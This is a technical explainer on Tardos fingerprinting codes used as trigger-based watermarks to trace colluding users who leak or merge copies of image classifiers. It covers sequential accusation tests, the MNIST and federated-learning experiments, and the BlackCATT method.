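The figures in the next table are calculated from this formula, not measured. They are for ten labels that each have probability 0.1, with τ = 0.038 and ε = 10⁻⁶. They assume that colluders answer with the label of a random member of their group and that every copy gives its planted labels.

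| Colluders | First term | Second term | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 15.7 | 19 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 31.5 | 44 |
| 6 | 110.5 | 94.5 | 205 |

A lone leaker matches every answer and gains 3 points each time. After 18 queries, the score is 54, below the threshold of 56.1. After 19, the score is 57, above the threshold of 56.5, so the owner can accuse the leaker. This threshold is stricter than necessary for a lone leaker, because an innocent user has only a one in a million chance of matching six answers out of six.

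At the number of queries listed in the table, each member of a coalition has roughly an even chance of exceeding the threshold, but the owner needs to catch only one. With two colluders and 44 queries, both stay below the threshold about one time in seven. With six colluders and 205 queries, the chance that all six stay below it is under 3 percent.

If colluders always use one member's labels, that member passes the threshold after 19 queries, like a lone leaker. They can delay being traced by always giving the label that the fewest of them hold. For five colluders, this raises the number of queries needed from about 155 to about 380. Marking violations also add queries. In the earlier example, two colluders' merged model gives a label that neither holds on 5 percent of triggers, which raises the count from 44 to 48.

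The owner has to plant enough triggers for the largest coalition they want to catch, and more if they expect several leaks. Investigating six colluders takes 205 queries, so 1,000 triggers would last for four such investigations. They would last for about 50 investigations of a lone leaker, which take fewer queries.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

The owner doesn't know how many people colluded, so they cannot choose the right number of queries in advance. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets them decide as the answers arrive. It keeps a running total of the log-likelihood ratios described earlier, which compare how probable each answer is if the user is guilty and if the user is innocent. If β is the allowed miss rate, the owner

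- accuses the user if the total rises above ln((1−β)/ε),
- clears the user if it falls below ln(β/(1−ε)), and
- otherwise asks another query.

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González used this test with ε = 10⁻⁶ and β = 10⁻³. The limits for these rates are 13.8 and −6.9 in natural logarithms. The paper gives them as 6 and −3, which are the same limits in base-10 logarithms. A program that adds natural logarithms but accuses at 6 guarantees a false accusation rate of at most about one in 400, instead of one in a million.

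The accusation limit works no matter how often the owner checks. Each sequence of matches and mismatches that brings the ratio to a million for the first time is at least a million times more probable for a colluder than for an innocent user. The total probability of these sequences is at most one for a colluder, so it is at most one in a million for an innocent user.

This argument requires the probabilities for innocent users to be right, and the owner already knows them from the bias vectors. A wrong guess about how colluders merged their copies makes the test slower or causes it to miss colluders, but it doesn't make innocent users more likely to be accused.

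If the owner assumes c colluders answer with the label of a random member, each match adds ln(1 + (1−p)/(cp)) to a user's score and each mismatch adds ln(1 − 1/c). For six colluders and p = 0.1, a match adds 0.92 and a mismatch subtracts 0.18. A colluder gains 0.092 per query on average and reaches the threshold of 13.8 after about 150 queries, compared with 205 for the Bernstein threshold. The same test would accuse a lone leaker after 16 matches in a row.

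A test designed for a single leaker would accuse a user after six matches, but one mismatch, which light retraining could cause, would permanently clear that user.

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González used their estimated score distributions for both colluders and innocent users instead of such a formula. If the estimates understated how often innocent users match on rare labels, those matches would count too heavily and the false accusation rate could exceed ε. An owner can avoid this risk by estimating only the colluders' distribution and calculating the innocent users' distribution from the biases.

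Clearing users is riskier than accusing them. Laarhoven (2015), in *Optimal sequential fingerprinting*, points out that a colluder can stay inactive at first, be cleared because of a low score, and then join in. A colluder whose copy contributes little to a merged network also scores low and looks innocent. Laarhoven therefore drops the lower limit, below which users are cleared, and accuses a user whose score reaches ln(1/ε). Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González keep the lower limit but stop only when every user's score is below it, and then clear the suspect model as a whole. This avoids clearing one colluder while another still looks suspicious.

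Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that when the owner knows both sets of probabilities, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's, whether the user is guilty or innocent. Laarhoven compared Wald's test with a sequential version of Tardos's scheme in a simulation with two labels, 1,000 users, ten colluders and ε = 10⁻⁶. Wald's test found all ten colluders after about 3,000 positions, while the Tardos version needed about 9,000. Laarhoven attributes part of the difference to the loose bounds used to set the Tardos version's parameters. For very large numbers of users and colluders, both methods need about 2c²L positions.

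Without a lower limit, Wald's test may continue indefinitely on an innocent user, but the owner has only m triggers. If the triggers run out before the test ends, the owner accuses nobody. This can let a leaker go undetected but cannot add a false accusation.

### Checking the score after every query

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González also accuse anyone whose Tardos score exceeds Z, which they recalculate after each query. The Bernstein bound covers only a single check after a preset number of queries, so it does not directly justify checking after every query. Adding the bounds for 1,000 checks guarantees only that the total risk of a false accusation is at most 1,000ε, or one in a thousand. The true risk is much smaller, because a score changes little from one query to the next.

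Laarhoven and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in pay television. In their dynamic scheme, the broadcaster compares every user's score with the same fixed Z after each position and disconnects anyone whose score exceeds it. They argue that this at most doubles the false accusation rate. Once an innocent user's score crosses Z, it is as likely to rise as to fall, so at least half of those who ever cross should still be above Z at the end.

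That argument depends on symmetric steps. With ten equally likely labels, an innocent user loses 0.33 points on an average of nine triggers in ten and gains 3 on the other, so someone who crosses the threshold just before the end will probably fall back below it.

The dynamic scheme can also catch every colluder, because when the broadcaster disconnects one pirate, the others have to supply the programme from their own copies and so expose themselves. The owner of a neural network cannot expect this, because a merged network keeps the same weights after an accusation, and the accused user's labels stay in it. The scheme that Laarhoven, Oosterwijk and Doumen designed for more than two labels is even less suitable. Each user's next symbol depends on the pirates' last output, but the owner of a network must choose all the labels before training.

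The derivation of Bernstein's bound provides a rule that allows unlimited checks. For a fixed positive λ below 3√τ, each query multiplies the average of e^(λS) for an innocent user by at most e^ψ, where ψ = (λ²/2)/(1 − λ/(3√τ)). Dividing e^(λS) by e^(ψt) therefore gives a quantity that starts at one and never rises on average. As with Wald's ratio, the chance that it ever reaches 1/ε is at most ε. The owner can therefore accuse a user as soon as

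S > L/λ + (ψ/λ)t.

The right-hand side is linear in t and equals 49.9 + 0.263t for τ = 0.038, ε = 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.277. A fixed threshold also works without doubling, because the Bernstein threshold for 1,000 queries is valid at every earlier check too.

The next table compares these rules under the same assumptions as before. The figures for two and six colluders show roughly when a colluder's average score reaches the limit.

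| Rule | Risk to one innocent user over 1,000 checks | 1 colluder | 2 colluders | 6 colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculated Z | see below | 19 | 44 | 205 |
| Recalculated Z, with ε divided by 1,000 | at most ε | 29 | 66 | 308 |
| Fixed Z of 192 | at most ε | 64 | 128 | 383 |
| Straight line | at most ε | 19 | 40 | 210 |
| Wald's test, designed for six | at most ε | 16 | 33 | 150 |

The straight-line threshold needs almost no more queries than the recalculated Z, and slightly fewer for two colluders. The fixed Z is slow against small coalitions because the owner has to set it high enough for all 1,000 queries.

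Such lines also bound the risk that the published practice adds. With τ = 0.038, nobody can exceed the recalculated Z before the 11th query. Four lines with different values of λ are enough for at least one to lie below Z at every query from the 11th to the 1,000th. Any score that exceeds Z therefore also exceeds one of the lines, so the total risk to an innocent user is at most 4ε, or four in a million.

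Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González accuse a user who fails either this check or Wald's test, so an innocent user's total risk of being accused is at most five in a million if the estimated distributions are accurate. For 100 users, the chance of accusing anyone innocent in one investigation is then at most one in 2,000, instead of the intended one in 10,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶. An owner can keep both checks and restore the intended guarantee by dividing ε by five, which raises L, and therefore the number of queries, by about 12 percent.

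## Tests on small image classifiers

In 2023, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González ran the first test of Tardos codes on neural networks. They trained 100 copies of a small classifier on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The network has three convolutional layers, which respond to small patterns in the image, and a final layer with one output per digit. They trained each copy for ten passes over three quarters of the images, and also taught it its own labels for the same 1,000 triggers. They designed the code for up to six colluders.

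The researchers drew 500 coalitions of each size at random from the 100 copies and merged each coalition's copies by averaging their weights. In preliminary runs, picking each weight at random from one of the copies gave similar results. They then attacked some of the merged models further, either by fine-tuning them for ten more passes on the held-back quarter of the images or by pruning them, which set 80 percent of the filters' weights to zero.

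The marks reduced accuracy only slightly. Unmarked networks classified 97.64 percent of digits correctly, and networks with both the trigger labels and a white-box mark in their weights classified 97.46 percent correctly, a difference of about 32 errors on the 17,500 held-back images.

When one of the 100 users leaked a copy alone, the owner needed 18 queries on average to identify them, compared with 600 for separate sets of triggers. The earlier calculations for ten equally likely labels gave similar figures to the 18, with 16 queries for the sequential test and 19 for the accusation threshold. The comparison with 600 queries is somewhat unfair to separate triggers, because an owner who dropped each user at the first wrong answer would need only about 116.

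The owner had an advantage in these tests because the sequential test used score distributions measured beforehand on models merged in the same way. Real colluders might merge their copies differently. There were no misses among 2,500 coalitions of six. If the coalitions were independent, this would show that the miss rate is probably below about 0.12 percent, but they all came from the same 100 copies, so the evidence is weaker than that.

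### How often merged models broke the marking assumption

The next table gives the measured marking violation rates.

| Model | No further attack | After fine-tuning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% |
| Two copies merged | 4.3% | 15.1% | 31.7% |
| Six copies merged | 5.6% | 15.6% | 29.0% |

After pruning, the violation rate is slightly lower for six copies than for two, even though the pruned models made from six copies were closer to answering at random. With ten equally likely labels, random answers would violate the assumption on 81 percent of triggers for two users but only 53 percent for six.

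Violations lower the coalition mean μ. Suppose that ten labels are equally likely, that violations strike triggers at random with rate v, and that the model otherwise gives the label of a random member. A trigger without a violation adds 3 to the total of the c members' scores on average. A violation subtracts 1/3 from each member's score, so

μ = 3(1 − v) − vc/3.

For two colluders and v = 0.317, this gives 2.05 − 0.21 = 1.84. With this value, the earlier formula gives 84 queries instead of 44. The next table applies the same calculation to the other measured rates, with τ = 0.038 and ε = 10⁻⁶. Its last column assumes that six colluders' merged model gives their most common label, which raises μ to 4.73 when there are no violations. For two colluders, the two strategies have the same effect.

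| Violations at the rate measured after | Two colluders: μ, queries | Six, random member: μ, queries | Six, majority: μ, queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violations | 3.00, 44 | 3.00, 205 | 4.73, 104 |
| Averaging only | 2.84, 47 | 2.72, 239 | 4.36, 118 |
| Averaging and fine-tuning | 2.45, 57 | 2.22, 330 | 3.68, 150 |
| Averaging and pruning | 1.84, 84 | 1.55, 597 | 2.78, 231 |

These figures were calculated for an average coalition member, not measured. Even the highest is well below the 1,000 available triggers, which helps explain why the owner caught every coalition. If the merged models had followed a random member, an owner with only 250 triggers would have missed many coalitions of six after pruning.

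Existing proofs give little assurance that the codes work at these violation rates. *An improvement of discrete Tardos fingerprinting codes* (Nuida, Fujitsu and colleagues, 2009) proves that a two-label code can tolerate some violations, but its conditions allow them at no more than about 6 percent of all positions for two colluders and 0.6 percent for six. The 5.6 percent measured for six merged copies is about ten times the limit for six colluders. *Fingerprinting codes under the weak marking assumption* (2018) derives a minimum length for codes with any number of labels when some are distorted, but its formulas for applying existing Tardos codes cover only two labels.

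### Why a high concentration worked better

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González ran the experiment with κ = 0.1, which makes the bias vectors lopsided, and κ = 100, which makes the labels almost equally likely. The owner needed fewer queries with κ = 100, including after fine-tuning and pruning. They took this as a sign that averaging small networks has an effect similar to majority voting.

The theory supports this interpretation. If six colluders use majority voting, μ is about 4.7 with equally likely labels but only 1.2 at κ = 0.1 without a cutoff, so a long code would need about 16 times as many queries at κ = 0.1. The difference in the experiment must have been much smaller, because the cutoff of 0.038 removed many of the lopsided bias vectors.

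For coalitions of up to six, a high κ is a reasonable choice even if the owner wrongly expects the colluders to use majority voting. If six colluders always gave the label that the fewest of them held, μ would be about 1.4 with equally likely labels, compared with 1.2 for majority voting at κ = 0.1. A high κ becomes dangerous only for coalitions of more than ten.

A high κ also reduced the number of queries needed to clear a model that did not come from any of the copies, from an average of 301 at κ = 0.1 to 226 at κ = 100. Clearing a model takes much longer than catching a lone leaker because the owner stops only when every user's total is below the lower limit. With equally likely labels and a test designed for six colluders who follow a random member, one innocent user's total reaches that limit after about 95 queries on average. Among 100 users, the one with the most chance matches needs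 nearly 300. An owner who wants to save triggers may therefore prefer to stop after a fixed number of queries without formally clearing the model.

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues later found false accusations at κ = 100, mainly when someone heavily pruned a merged model and then retrained it. Pruning removed most of the marks, and retraining then restored the network's preferences among the classes. The triggers in that work also changed during training, so they may have depended on the users' labels. The fixed triggers of 2023 avoid this weakness.

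### Noise, digits and blends of the two

The operator of a stolen network can easily recognise noise triggers, so Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González also tried two less conspicuous kinds. The first kind consisted of ordinary digits held out of training for the real task. The second blended 90 percent digit with 10 percent noise, and the networks also learned the original digits with their correct labels.

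Ordinary digits worked worst because merging pulled the answers towards the correct digit, which increased marking violations and the number of queries. Suppose, as a simplified example, that two copies are given a handwritten 4, and both score "4" at 3 from their general training on digits. Copy A has also memorised the planted label "7" for this image, with a score of 5, and copy B has memorised "2" with the same score. Each copy alone outputs its planted label. If averaging the weights averages the scores, "7" and "2" each fall to 2.5 while "4" stays at 3, so the merged model answers "4". This makes colluders harder to catch but does not put innocent users at greater risk of being accused.

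Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González considered the blended triggers a possible compromise between an innocent appearance and a reasonable number of queries. These triggers may work better than plain digits because the network has to use the noise to tell a blend from the original image, so it links the planted label to the noise as well as the digit's shape. The experiment did not test this explanation or whether an operator could detect the faint noise.

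### Why copies need the same starting weights

Tracing failed in the 2023 experiment when the copies had different starting weights. An earlier experiment shows that starting weights also strongly affect how well an averaged network classifies images. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) trained pairs of small digit classifiers, each on its own 600 images, and averaged their weights. The averaged network was much worse than either original when their starting weights differed, but better than both on the full training set when they started with the same weights. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so the fifth neuron in one network may have the same function as the ninetieth in another, and averaging them by position then mixes unrelated functions. Networks that start with the same weights tend to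 keep corresponding neurons in the same positions.

An owner could train each copy from different starting weights so that averaging copies would produce a useless network, but colluders can get around this defence. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier methods that reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging, and reports that very wide networks need no reordering. Averaging independently trained digit classifiers with layers 16 times the usual width lowered accuracy by only about 0.5 percentage points. For ResNet-20, a deeper network for photographs, at 32 times its usual width, the drop was 2.7 points. These experiments had no triggers, so they do not show whether planted labels would survive averaging. If the labels were lost, different starting weights would let colluders make a working network that the owner could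 not trace.

### What went wrong in federated training

In the 2023 experiment, the owner had all the data and trained each copy separately. In 2024, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González tested the same network and code in federated learning, where the copies have to learn from one another's updates. Their test had 100 participants, who each held 525 digits, and used noise triggers and κ = 100.

In each of 1,640 rounds, ten participants each used 16 of their own images to calculate corrections to their copies. The server averaged these corrections and applied the result to all 100 copies. It then trained each copy on its own trigger labels and marked its weights. For each coalition size, the table shows how often the owner failed to catch any member across 500 random coalitions, even with all 1,000 triggers.

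| Further attack | One participant | Two participants | Six participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 84.2% | 87.6% | 100% |
| Pruning | 71.8% | 82.4% | 100% |

The individual copies gave their planted labels with almost perfect accuracy, so an owner who tested only those copies would have thought the marks worked. Averaging two copies let 497 of 500 coalitions escape. A calculation from the threshold shows that averaging destroyed most of the labels in the coalitions that escaped. With 1,000 queries and nearly equal label probabilities, two colluders can escape only if their model gives a label that neither holds on at least about 68 percent of triggers. A model answering at random would do so on 81 percent.

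Fine-tuning or pruning the averaged model unexpectedly made coalitions of two slightly easier to catch. Fine-tuning probably has this effect because extra training on real digits repairs some of the damage from averaging. It is less clear why pruning does. In both cases, the owner still missed more than four in five coalitions.

### How shared updates weakened the marks

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González proposed that the shared updates had pushed the memory of the triggers into a few weak neurons. If a mark has disturbed how a participant's copy classifies real digits, that participant's updates partly compensate for it. The server then applies those updates to copies with different marks, which they don't suit. This is one way traces of a participant's mark can leak into the other copies.

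The neurons that matter most for reading digits receive the largest corrections, so the next round is likely to disturb any label stored in them. After many rounds, the labels may remain only in neurons that are hardly used for reading digits. To check this, the researchers fed the triggers to a copy and measured the outputs of its third convolutional layer. Far fewer outputs exceeded 0.1 than in copies trained without shared updates. This supports the explanation but does not prove that the small number of active neurons caused the misses.

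Copies trained with a separate set of triggers for each participant also lost their planted labels when averaged, so neither the sharing of triggers nor the Tardos code caused the failure. The white-box marks were not affected in the same way, because training each copy towards its own mark also cancelled traces of the other marks.

### Spreading the memory with dropout

As a remedy, the researchers proposed dropout, a common training method that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. Any neuron may be missing, so the network has to spread what it memorises over many. The researchers added dropout before every layer, with a 20 percent chance of switching off each input.

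With dropout, the owner caught at least one member of every coalition in the test, including after fine-tuning and pruning. Even in pruned models, catching a member took fewer than half of the triggers on average (97 queries for six participants). Dropout also helped the copies learn the real task, which they had learned noticeably more slowly with plain marking.

The figure of 97 is another sign that averaging small networks resembles majority voting. A rough calculation suggests that the first of six colluders would pass the threshold after about 130 queries if the merged model followed a random member and never violated the marking assumption. The pruned models took fewer queries, even though pruning normally causes many violations.

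Training 100 copies on the triggers in every round requires a lot of computation, so the researchers also tested a lighter schedule. The server marked the copies in every round of the first two passes through the data, every tenth round of the next two, and every hundredth round of the last. This cut the number of marking steps from 1,640 to about 725. The owner still caught every coalition, but the average number of queries needed to trace a coalition of six after pruning rose from 97 to 140.

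The lighter schedule concentrates the marking at the start because participants can leak an unfinished copy. The researchers reasoned that a copy needs protection as soon as it outperforms the network a participant could train alone, which averaged 85.91 percent accuracy. Choosing such a schedule in advance requires knowing roughly how quickly the network learns.

### Storing labels in the weights that matter

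Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González tried to strengthen the marks further in *Collusion-resistant Black-box Watermarking in Federated Learning through Weight Relevance Analysis* (2025). They kept the same network, digits and code, and trained with dropout. Before marking a copy, the server scaled down the weights that seemed least important to the real task. This was meant to make the planted labels depend more on the important weights, which colluders cannot change much if they want a working network.

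The server has no digits of its own, so it has to judge importance from the weights themselves. The study compared two rules:

- Exponential weighting treats large weights as important. It multiplies each weight θ by e^(2|θ|) and divides by the largest such factor in the layer. If the largest weight is 0.3, it stays the same, while weights near zero shrink to about 55 percent of their size.
- Variance scaling treats weights that are similar in all copies as important, since they probably serve the shared task. If the standard deviation of a weight across the copies is σ, the rule shrinks the most variable weight in a layer by a factor of e^(−100σ²). For σ = 0.05, this leaves about 78 percent of its size.

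The researchers tested 500 coalitions of each size, with one, two, six and ten members. The cutoff was chosen for six colluders, so the coalitions of ten were larger than it was designed for. Both rules generally needed fewer queries on average than dropout alone, including after pruning, but variance scaling did not perform as well after fine-tuning.

The study also measured how far weights in the last layer moved during fine-tuning. Weights that move a lot are poorly suited to storing a label. With plain marking, the largest average changes were about 0.021. Dropout reduced them to 0.009, and combining dropout with either scaling rule reduced them to 0.007, the same as in unmarked federated networks. Plain marking also made the weights vary far more between copies than between separately trained networks, which suggests that much of the variation came from incompatible updates and not from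 the marks alone.

All three experiments used the same small network and a task so easy that straight-line boundaries can nearly separate the digits. They also gave every participant a similar mix of digits, whereas real participants, such as hospitals, may see very different patients. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues later found that neither dropout nor weight scaling had a significant effect on the deeper networks they tested.

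## Training copies whose labels survive averaging

In deeper networks such as VGG16 and ResNet18, each copy learns its trigger labels, but the average of two copies produces outputs that bear little relation to either copy's labels. One likely reason is that averaging preserves what the copies share and weakens the rest. *Fuse to Forget* (2023) describes averaging six models that had learned the same task, each with a different shortcut, a superficial cue that gives away the right answer. The averaged model still performed the task but had lost the shortcuts. The six models used similar weights for the task but different weights for each shortcut. If only one of six copies has changed a weight, averaging shrinks that change to a sixth, but a change that all six share stays at full strength. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) reports the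 same effect in image models.

A user's trigger labels resemble those shortcuts because all copies learn to recognise photographs, but perhaps only one learns to call a particular noise image "cat". Ordinary training corrects each copy's mistakes separately, without adjusting for how the network halfway between two copies behaves. BlackCATT, which Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues introduced in February 2026, also trains that halfway network.

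### A loss for simulated coalitions

The server applies the participants' averaged changes to every user's copy and then trains each copy on the triggers, as in the 2024 federated experiments. It keeps the copies separate because replacing them with one common network would mean planting all the labels again, which tends to either disrupt the real task or leave the labels too weak.

Let θ_j stand for the weights of user j's copy and W_j for the triggers with user j's labels. The ordinary training loss is the cross-entropy CE(W_j, θ_j). For one trigger, this is −ln of the probability that the copy gives to the planted label. To simulate collusion, the server picks several other users at random (five in the experiments) and averages user j's copy with each of theirs in turn. For user m, the average is

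θ_jm = (θ_j + θ_m)/2,

and the extra loss for user j is

L_CA = Σ_m min(CE(W_j, θ_jm), CE(W_m, θ_jm)).

Suppose user j holds "cat" on a trigger, user m holds "dog", and their averaged network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.1. The errors are 0.51 for "cat" and 2.30 for "dog". The loss counts only the smaller error, so training pushes the average further towards "cat", the label it already favours, and one round does not undo the last. Adding both errors would instead push the average towards splitting its probability evenly between the two labels.

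As printed, the formula compares the two users' errors over the whole trigger set, which would push each averaged network towards one user's entire codeword. The accompanying text describes choosing a label, which suggests a separate choice for each trigger. Under either reading, the training favours averaged networks that satisfy the marking assumption.

The server multiplies L_CA by 0.1 and adds it to the ordinary loss, which keeps each copy's own answers correct. It simulates only pairs of colluders, mixing their copies in equal shares. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues reason that an unequal mixture would expose the colluder with the larger share.

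### Adjusting the triggers

Copies must differ enough to give different answers to the same noise image, but large differences make their shared updates less compatible. BlackCATT alters the trigger images so that copies with smaller differences still give different answers.

After training the copies, the server works out for each pixel whether a brighter or darker value would lower the total loss of all users, and moves the pixel one step in that direction:

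x ← x − s × sign(∇_x Σ_j L_j).

Here x is the trigger image, L_j is user j's total loss and s is the step size. The experiments used one step of size 1 per round and kept each pixel within 64 of its starting value. Attackers use the same technique, called projected gradient descent, to find small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it.

The paper prints a plus sign in this formula, which would raise the loss. The server compares all versions of the triggers, including the original, and keeps the one with the lowest loss, so a program using the plus sign would usually leave the triggers unchanged.

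### Keeping the copies compatible

Networks with batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network according to their typical average and spread, need a further term. Copies with different weights have signals with different averages and spreads, so one set of scaling values does not suit them all. The copies then drift apart, and the shared updates become useless or harmful. ResNet18 has such layers, but the VGG16 network in these experiments does not.

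The extended method, BlackCATT+FR, holds the copies together by comparing their outputs on a set of reference images. The added loss is

L_FR = the average over reference images x of D_KL(f_j(x) ‖ f_avg(x)),

where f_j(x) is the list of class probabilities from user j's copy and f_avg(x) is the list from the average of all users' copies. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far the first list is from the second and is zero when they are identical. The server adds 0.1 times this term to the loss. The copies can therefore disagree on triggers while the term keeps them close on natural images.

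The reference images need no labels and can be unrelated to the real task. The experiments mostly used 500 paintings from the WikiArt collection as reference images for classifiers of everyday objects and animals. Images closer to the task gave similar results, so a server that knows little about the participants' data can still use the method.

### How often coalitions escaped

In the main experiments, the researchers trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. By default, there were 20 users, 10 of whom took part in each round, and 250 triggers. For each of 100 random coalitions, the researchers averaged the members' copies. With the false accusation rate ε set at one in a million, they counted how often the owner accused no one even after using every trigger.

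Plain training let the owner trace a single leaker but not a coalition. After 1,500 rounds with BlackCATT, no coalition of two escaped on VGG16 or ResNet18. Coalitions of five escaped 54 percent of the time on VGG16 but never on ResNet18.

Much of the difference between the networks probably comes from the number of classes. With ten labels, κ = 0.5 and a merged model that always gives a random member's label, the coalition mean μ is about 2.3. After 250 queries, each of five colluders would average about 116 points, below the threshold of 141, so many coalitions would escape even if every label survived averaging. With a hundred labels, μ is about 8 and each colluder would average about 400 points, above the threshold of 313. By this calculation, the owner of the ten-class network would need roughly 325 triggers for the average member of a coalition of five to reach the threshold.

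The owner could also trace most coalitions that merged their copies in a way training had not simulated, taking each layer whole from a randomly chosen member's copy.

### Copies leaked before training ended

Copies leaked from an earlier round are harder to trace with BlackCATT because the triggers keep changing after that round. The next table gives miss rates for such leaks, first for two colluders and then for five.

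| Network and round of the leak | Accuracy on photographs | Missed with triggers from the same round | Missed with triggers from round 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, 250 | 86.5% | 63%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| VGG16, 500 | 87.5% | 0%, 50% | 20%, 94% |
| VGG16, 1,000 | 87.6% | 0%, 55% | 0%, 81% |
| ResNet18, 250 | 68.9% | 8%, 82% | 72%, 100% |
| ResNet18, 500 | 69.4% | 0%, 13% | 0%, 39% |
| ResNet18, 1,000 | 69.7% | 0%, 1% | 0%, 11% |

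Early leaks are a serious gap. Two colluders who merged their VGG16 copies at round 250 lost only about one percentage point of accuracy compared with the final network, and the owner never caught them with the final triggers. Storing old versions of the trigger set can reduce the problem, but the owner may not know which round a suspect model comes from. Trying several versions takes more queries and gives innocent users more chances to score highly.

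Adjusting the triggers more times in each round protects the copies sooner. On ResNet18, the miss rate for two colluders fell to about one half by round 255 with one adjustment per round and by round 125 with five. Five adjustments lowered the best accuracy from 70.5 to 69.5 percent. They also cut the miss rate from 72 to 43 percent for copies leaked at round 250 and tested with the final triggers. The figure for round 255 fits poorly with the table above, where the miss rate is already 8 percent at round 250 with matching triggers, so these results may vary considerably between runs.

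With a larger trigger set, the owner could also catch colluders earlier, while many of the triggers were still unreliable. With more users, the network took longer to learn both the real task and the labels. However, it was less accurate when protection began, so adding users did not give colluders a better unprotected model to leak.

### Pruning, missing components and natural triggers

Colluders may try to erase the labels after merging their copies. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues pruned merged networks by setting their smallest weights to zero, then retrained them for five passes over all the colluders' training data. Heavier pruning let more coalitions escape but lowered accuracy on photographs. Larger coalitions were harder to catch, partly because they had more data for repairing the network. The owner was still likely to catch coalitions of up to three colluders on CIFAR-10 and up to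 four on CIFAR-100.

The researchers also removed one component of the method at a time. Without trigger adjustment, the copies learned both tasks much more slowly, especially the labels. Without the simulated coalitions, the copies learned quickly, but merged models violated the marking assumption more often and tracing was less efficient. Without the reference images, ResNet18's copies became less similar to one another.

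To make the triggers less conspicuous than noise, another test started from WikiArt paintings and limited the changes to 16 per pixel instead of 64. These triggers looked more natural, but they slightly lowered accuracy on the real task and raised the marking violation rate. The owner therefore needs more queries to trace a coalition, which partly offsets the benefit of hiding the triggers. The experiments did not measure whether an operator could detect either kind of trigger.

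### Measuring false accusations

Adjusting the triggers may make them depend on users' labels, and the limit on false accusations assumes that they don't. The main experiments produced no false accusations at ε = 10⁻⁶, but an error expected once in a million tests would rarely appear. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues therefore loosened the threshold to ε = 0.1 and counted the errors.

For models merged from real copies, the owner accused no innocent users when there were one or two colluders. With five colluders, the owner accused an innocent user in 1.0 percent of cases among 20 users, 4.2 percent among 40 and 1.0 percent among 60. These figures understate how often innocent users score highly, because the procedure stops at the first accusation and a colluder usually crosses the threshold first.

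A second test removed this advantage by using 250 networks never trained on any triggers. The owner checked them against the 60 users of a ResNet18 system and accused someone in 21 cases (8.4 percent).

Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues describe this rate as close to the theoretical limit, ε, of 10 percent, but that limit applies to one particular innocent user, while the measured rate counts an accusation of any of the 60. The corresponding limit for the whole group is 60 × 0.1, which is more than one and therefore doesn't constrain the rate. Divided among the 60 users, the measured rate is about 0.14 percent each, or about one-seventieth of ε.

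Chance alone could explain that rate. If all 100 labels were equally likely and independent of the triggers, an innocent user would have about a 0.13 percent chance of crossing the ε = 0.1 threshold at some point during 250 queries, and the owner would accuse at least one of 60 users about 7 percent of the time. This comparison is rough because the real biases vary, which makes lucky matches on rare labels count for more, but it gives no sign of a strong link between triggers and labels.

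The test would probably have revealed a link that affected many users. Suppose, again with 100 equally likely labels, that a link raised a user's chance of matching each answer from 1 to 5 percent. After 250 queries, this user would reach the ten matches required for ε = 0.1 about four times in five, but would reach the 34 required for ε = 10⁻⁶ less than once in a million investigations.

The test cannot confirm a false accusation rate of 10⁻⁶. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent trials, even if none produces an error. The 250 unrelated networks provide 15,000 comparisons with individual users, and these are far from independent because every network was tested on the same triggers and compared with the same 60 codewords. The test could easily miss a link that arises only with an unlucky codebook or only after a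 particular attack.

### Why κ = 100 led to false accusations

The false accusations at κ = 100 fell on specific innocent users, mainly with VGG16, after the heavy pruning and retraining described earlier. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues attribute some of the risk to the choice of κ and cite Simone and Škorić, who warn against values above 0.5, but that warning concerns attacks that lower the colluders' scores. The limit on false accusations holds for any κ if the triggers are independent of the labels, so these accusations suggest that the adjusted triggers had come to depend on the labels.

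A high κ probably made this dependence more dangerous. With 20 users and ten equally likely labels, the most popular label on a trigger has about 4.3 holders on average, compared with two for the average label. If adjustment makes the image resemble that class, a retrained network may give the popular label even after losing the users' marks. Each match still earns 3 points, because the bias vector gives the label a probability of one in ten. In the extreme case, where the model always gave the most popular label, the average user would gain about 0.4 points per query, or 94 over 250 queries. The threshold is 141, so a user who held popular labels more often than most could cross it.

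At κ = 0.5, the most popular label usually has a high probability in the bias vector, so a match on it adds less to the score. Besides protecting against hostile merging strategies, the lower κ therefore offers some protection when the triggers are not fully independent, though it does not restore the guarantee.

### Larger groups and uneven data

The BlackCATT experiments had at most 60 users, and the method would be harder to apply to much larger groups. With 20 users, there are 190 possible pairs, and the server simulates 100 merged networks per round, so over 1,500 rounds it simulates each pair nearly 800 times. With 1,000 users, it would have to simulate 5,000 merged networks per round and would still simulate each pair only about 15 times in the same number of rounds. It is unknown whether the labels of such rarely simulated pairs would survive averaging.

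As in the digit experiments, all participants had similar data. Uneven data would make the copies diverge even without marks. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues leave this case to future work, along with a server that participants cannot fully trust.

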